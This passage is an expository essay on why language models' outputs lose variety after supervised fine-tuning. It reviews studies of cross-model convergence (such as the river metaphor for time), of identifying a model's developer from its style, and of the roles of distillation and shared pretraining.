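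Chat templates may therefore not be a rival to transmission as an explanation for lost variety. If a template elicits the style of demonstrations that were all alike, the uniformity still came from the demonstrations. A developer could test this by training one model on varied demonstrations and another on uniform ones, both with the same template. If the template narrowed both models' outputs equally, the format would be a cause in its own right. If it narrowed only the second model's outputs, it would just be eliciting what the demonstration writers had in common.

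Using the base model during generation can also recover some variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues weighted the base model and the assistant equally when choosing each token, but allowed only tokens that were likely under the assistant. Stories became modestly more varied in four of the five models, without a loss of quality. Since the method used only tokens that were already likely, some of the missing alternatives were still available in the assistant after training, but it chose them too rarely.

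### Removal of wrong answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. If 8 of 16 answers to a sum are correct and the other 8 are different mistakes, a model that learns to do the sum will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is harmless. Writers and reviewers also try to remove mistakes, so a well-run style-guide project would reduce variety in this way even if its guide never mentioned style.

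For six tasks where software can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Variety also fell among the correct answers, and that drop cannot come from removing mistakes.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
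| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

In mathematics, the removal of mistakes accounted for roughly 40% of the apparent collapse in variety. On HumanEval, it accounted for nearly all of the collapse by this measure, although Think's correct programs were still rather alike in structure. Among correct answers, Think, the line with only two teachers, kept more variety than Instruct. This is another reason not to read the two lines as a simple comparison between few teachers and many.

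Sampling 16 answers and taking the most common can improve accuracy, but the remaining narrowing reduces the benefit. On GSM8K, this kind of voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's, partly because Think had little room to improve at 93% and partly because its answers were so similar that extra attempts provided almost no new information. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

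Tasks without a single right answer test the style-guide hypothesis more clearly. On stories, the distance in meaning fell by 63% in both Think and Instruct. A judging model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. But good stories come in far more than the two or three kinds these models tended to write, and removing bad stories would not by itself make the good ones alike. On PRISM, which covers contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. That loss is harder to justify as quality control, and a rule that all answers must take a neutral position could produce it.

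### An experiment with annotations

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a 2026 paper by Springer and colleagues, tests whether SFT can teach a model how to answer without narrowing what it writes about. They trained base models on passages preceded by short tags giving their topic, place, people or events. The models learned to predict a plausible set of tags and then a passage to match.

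During SFT, every example answer also had tags in front of it. The models could see these tags but were not trained to predict them. This was meant to change how the models wrote about a subject while keeping their choice of subject as varied as before SFT. After training, the models responded to a prompt by writing their own tags and then an answer, and the researchers discarded the tags.

Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of every story, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the average entropy of these labels. It is 0 if all the stories have the same labels, and it rises as the number of different labels grows and the stories are spread more evenly among them.

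| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model kept all the diversity of its annotated base model, which scored 8.27. In one example, ordinary SFT produced a story about a girl called Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean, while the annotated model produced one set in Baghdad about a young woman called Amira. Accuracy on standard tests was about the same with either method. On GSM8K, for example, the largest annotated model scored 36.4% and the ordinary one 35.4%.

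The tags were necessary both before and after SFT. When Springer and colleagues added annotations only during SFT, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. When they trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model with annotations throughout but made it answer without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01. Its stories were then almost as alike as those from ordinary SFT, because the variety had come from its choice of tags.

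This is good evidence that ordinary SFT can narrow a model's choice of subject along with its style, and that the loss is avoidable. It also suggests how a guide mostly about tone might affect more than tone. A company that wants polite, well-organised answers has to demonstrate them with particular stories and advice, and ordinary SFT trains the model on these as well as on the style. But Springer and colleagues used an existing collection of demonstrations, not one produced by writers following a single guide.

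Other results in the paper help to distinguish narrow data from faulty learning. Models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the demonstrations more closely or had trained on more of them. If the main problem were that a small sample makes some answers look too common, more examples should have helped, as they eventually did in the survey experiments. The result makes more sense if the demonstrations as a whole were less varied than the base model's output. It could also mean that longer training narrows a model regardless of the data.

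To rule that out, Springer and colleagues changed the variety of the data while keeping the amount fixed. They drew subsets of about 200,000 stories from a collection of two million short synthetic stories labelled by topic and persona. Some subsets covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions, and others covered 8, 12 or 23 personas. They then trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on each subset and labelled the stories those models wrote.

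With ordinary SFT, models trained on stories with fewer topics or personas also used fewer of them in their own stories. This is the most direct support for the last link in the chain, from dataset to model, because neither the number of examples nor a later stage of training can explain the difference. The variety of the annotated models' stories depended much less on the variety of the training stories, and for personas it hardly depended on it at all.

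## Whether models from different companies differ as the theory predicts

If each company's style guide acts like a separate teacher, each company's model should answer similarly each time but differently from other companies' models. Concerted transmission by reviewers who agree with each other predicts the same pattern. If models from all companies give the same answers, either their style guides are nearly identical or the similarity has another source.

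### Convergence between models

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues. The paper collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared the answers' embeddings using a score that is 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model often added little variety.

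They also took all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. All 50 would have come from one model if every model answered in its own way. The number of companies may be smaller than eight, because some companies had more than one model in the study. For example, two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

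*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, points out that the figure of eight needs a second reference point, the number expected if the models were interchangeable. In that case, 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 models, since each model would have a 12.5% chance of being absent. Eight is closer to the figure for completely distinct models than to 22.

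Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which are only about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share, so shared topics do not explain all of the similarity.

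The original study also had no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Their own data still show strong agreement on this metaphor. They asked each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. So did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. The weaver, which Jiang and colleagues had described as a second cluster, appeared in only 13.6% of the first set of answers and 3.3% of the second. But time is an extreme example. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the main idea in samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about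 nature.

### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problems of embeddings by asking for single words. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and hammer 95% of those for a tool. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 28 of the 96 requests, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers.

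For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of people's answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cites a similar result by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creativity tasks resembled each other more than people's did. These comparisons used short, artificial tasks, but they provide the human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked.

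Twenty companies are unlikely to have told their writers to prefer oaks. Unusual choices also did not always divide by company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while the company's Claude Sonnet 5 gave significantly more conventional answers overall. One of OpenAI's models also chose mango every time. Still, related models shared some rare answers more often than Parikh expected from their general tendency to avoid common ones.

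### Recognising the company

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote an answer. After training on 10,000 answers from each, it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

They repeated the test with four smaller assistants from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, and with their base models. They also altered the texts to find out which features made the models identifiable. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

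| Text given to the classifier | Five assistants | Four smaller assistants | Their base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Only formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

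This appears to fit the theory, especially for formatting, which distinguished the assistants far better than their base models, but the base models were continuing web text, mostly in plain prose, so they had less opportunity to show formatting habits. The base models' 87.3% on full texts also shows that much of the difference between companies exists before anyone writes a demonstration.

Models can differ even when they have the same teachers. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, cites evidence that models trained on identical data can acquire recognisable habits through randomness in training. This resembles copying error, except that the learner is a whole model and the error affects all its answers.

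Models from the same company are harder to distinguish, as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues could tell apart any two assistants from different companies at least 96% of the time, but they could tell apart two of Alibaba's Qwen models of different sizes only 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the pair. But models in one family also share much of their pretraining data and methods, so a common guide is only one possible reason.

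Desai and colleagues, whose work on identifying human authors came up earlier, also asked models to name the company whose model had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from the other eight.

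According to the explanations given with correct answers, each company's models have a fairly consistent style. GPT models hedge, use aphorisms and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use clichés and pile up adjectives. A style guide could prescribe several of these habits, but nobody outside the companies can check which ones are in their guides.

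### Form and ideas

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different features of an answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, three of Google's four models listed several metaphors in 82% to 86% of their answers, while OpenAI's five models never did. Yet among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. If one company's model lists several metaphors 84% of the time and another's never does, one could identify the company correctly 92% of the time from this difference alone, even if both models always mention a river.

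Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much answers varied within and between models. Averaged over twelve topics, the total variance of the embeddings was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, or about 44%, was between them. For time, the share between models was 52%, the highest of the twelve topics, although most answers used the same main metaphor, a river. The choice of metaphor therefore probably explains little of the difference between models on this topic, and format, length and the details added to the river are more likely sources.

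This supports a rough division in which models from different companies differ in form but converge on the most common ideas. A tone guide could cause the differences in form but not easily the convergence. The division isn't clean, however, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still matched 58% of answers to the right one of five assistants from summaries in which another model had replaced the wording and layout.

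*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested this further with models from eight families. Its simpler classifier was right 81.4% of the time on the original answers. It was still right 55.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, after another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, openings and endings. A paraphrase can keep some of the original wording, and it also keeps the choice and order of points.

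The classifier's accuracy also depended on the task. When Modarres and colleagues trained it on other sets of prompts, it identified 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice and 88% of creative ones, but only 36% of rewritten texts. Rewriting fixes most of the content in advance, so a model's preferences have less effect on the text.

*StoryScope* (2026) provides more direct evidence that content differs too. It described 61,608 stories by narrative features, such as whether events follow in chronological order, and left out features of style. The narrative features were enough to attribute stories to one of six sources with an average F1 score of 0.684. Human stories were more varied in structure than AI ones. Models can therefore have recognisable storytelling habits and still all write within a narrower range than people do.

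Models, like the demonstration writers, can be easy to recognise even when the differences between them are small. A user who reads two models' answers about time may notice only that both compare it to a river.

### Similar guides and shared writers

One way to keep the transmission account is to suppose that the companies' guides are not independent. In the classroom example, the variance between class averages was about a² Var(T), where a is the weight on the teacher and T is the teacher's value. Suppose a share r of Var(T) comes from influences common to all companies, such as the same advice on clear writing. Any two guides then have a correlation of r. The common influences move every company's average in the same direction, so the variance between companies is about

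a²(1 − r) Var(T)

With a = 0.8, Var(T) = 9 and the earlier variance of 0.61 within each class, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between guides (r) | Variance between companies | Share of total variance that is between companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.76 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 49% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

If companies' style guides were only moderately similar, their models would still be easy to tell apart. The models would be nearly alike in a trait only if the guides agreed almost completely on it. Such agreement is plausible for broad rules, such as being polite or staying neutral on contested questions, because companies want to please similar customers and avoid similar scandals. It is much less plausible for formatting, where evidence from classifiers suggests that companies' models do differ.

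Companies may also share writers. Data vendors can serve several clients, and one contractor interviewed about OpenAI's projects had worked for several AI companies. In the classroom example, teachers who wrote 6 and 10 sentences produced class averages of 7.2 and 10.4 at a weight of 0.8. If two companies whose guides set those same lengths swap all their writers, and the writers keep the habits they have learned, the averages become 6.88 and 9.44. The gap shrinks by a fifth, from 3.2 sentences to 2.56.

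When the weight is only 0.2, the same exchange reduces the gap by four fifths, from 0.8 sentences to 0.16. Exchanging writers therefore mainly removes differences in traits that guides hardly influence, which may include ideas and examples. A vendor that trains or reviews writers for several clients could have a stronger effect, because it would be a second teacher shared by all those writers.

Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines as a possible cause of convergence but did not test this. If demonstration vendors are responsible, models from companies that share a vendor should be more alike than models from companies that don't, even after allowing for similar base models. Outsiders can't make this comparison without knowing who supplied each company's demonstrations.

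The one-word answers are also hard to explain by shared writers. SFT ideally reproduces the proportions in the writers' answers, so if every company used the same people's answers, the models would be alike but their answers would be no more concentrated than people's. Something else, such as preference training, would have to strengthen the majority choice. Parikh's most conventional models were heavily trained assistants from large companies, while models with little training after the base stage gave the most unusual answers.

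### Training on other models' outputs

A company can also use another company's model as the teacher, which is called distillation. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of this by first fine-tuning Meta's and Google's base models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Meta's assistant and the other on answers from Google's. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

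These experiments closely match the classroom model. Different learners became alike when they shared a teacher, and identical learners diverged when each had a different one. This is good evidence that SFT can create or remove differences between companies' models. But each teacher was a single model with a consistent style, and a group of writers following one guide may pass on a much weaker signal.

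Developers seem to have produced the same effect outside the laboratory. Desai and colleagues found that the three strongest models they tested attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both developers of distilling its models. For the two previous Kimi releases, Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of texts to Moonshot.

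Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess a famous company when it doesn't recognise a new release. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, the explanations mentioned specific habits of Claude's, including its dry wit, and mentioned them much less often for earlier releases from the same developers. Desai and colleagues found the same shift in a separate statistical analysis of style.

If several companies copy one model, distillation is one-to-many transmission, but the companies don't need similar guides or any human writers. The first company's guide might still influence competitors indirectly, through the answers they copy. Distillation should make models converge in style as well as ideas. It therefore explains models that sound like Claude or GPT well, but it less completely explains models that keep distinct styles and still share ideas such as rivers and oaks.

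### Shared pretraining text

Companies train their base models on much of the same web text, which could lead the models to favour the same ideas before any writer is involved. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 examples from LIMA, the small dataset described earlier, plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the form "X is a Y" but did not involve the topics or comparisons being tested. The model still clearly favoured one comparison for four of five topics, including time. Since the demonstrations did not contain these comparisons, the preferences most likely came from pretraining.

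They then added one metaphor for each topic, written for the exact prompt they would later use. The comparison in this metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers when it was the one the model already preferred, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. A metaphor of time as a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven repetitions, less than 1% of the training examples. If a company's guide contained one memorable metaphor, hundreds of writers could easily repeat it more often than that.

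Such repetition would give each company's model its own favourite metaphors, unless the guides used the same ones. It could explain an odd habit of one model, but pretraining better explains a shared preference like the river metaphor. Fortier and colleagues studied only one base model in these experiments, and its pretraining text may already have included chatbots' metaphors, so even this preference could partly come from earlier assistants.

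It is unclear how pretraining produces such strong favourites. Parikh calculates that if models chose words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the winning word in each category would get an average of 12% of the answers, not 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" less than 1%. In open models with published intermediate versions, Parikh found that SFT caused the largest single shift towards the answers other models give. This fits Fortier and colleagues' idea that SFT amplifies existing preferences, but the shift could also happen if the demonstrations came from models that already had those preferences.
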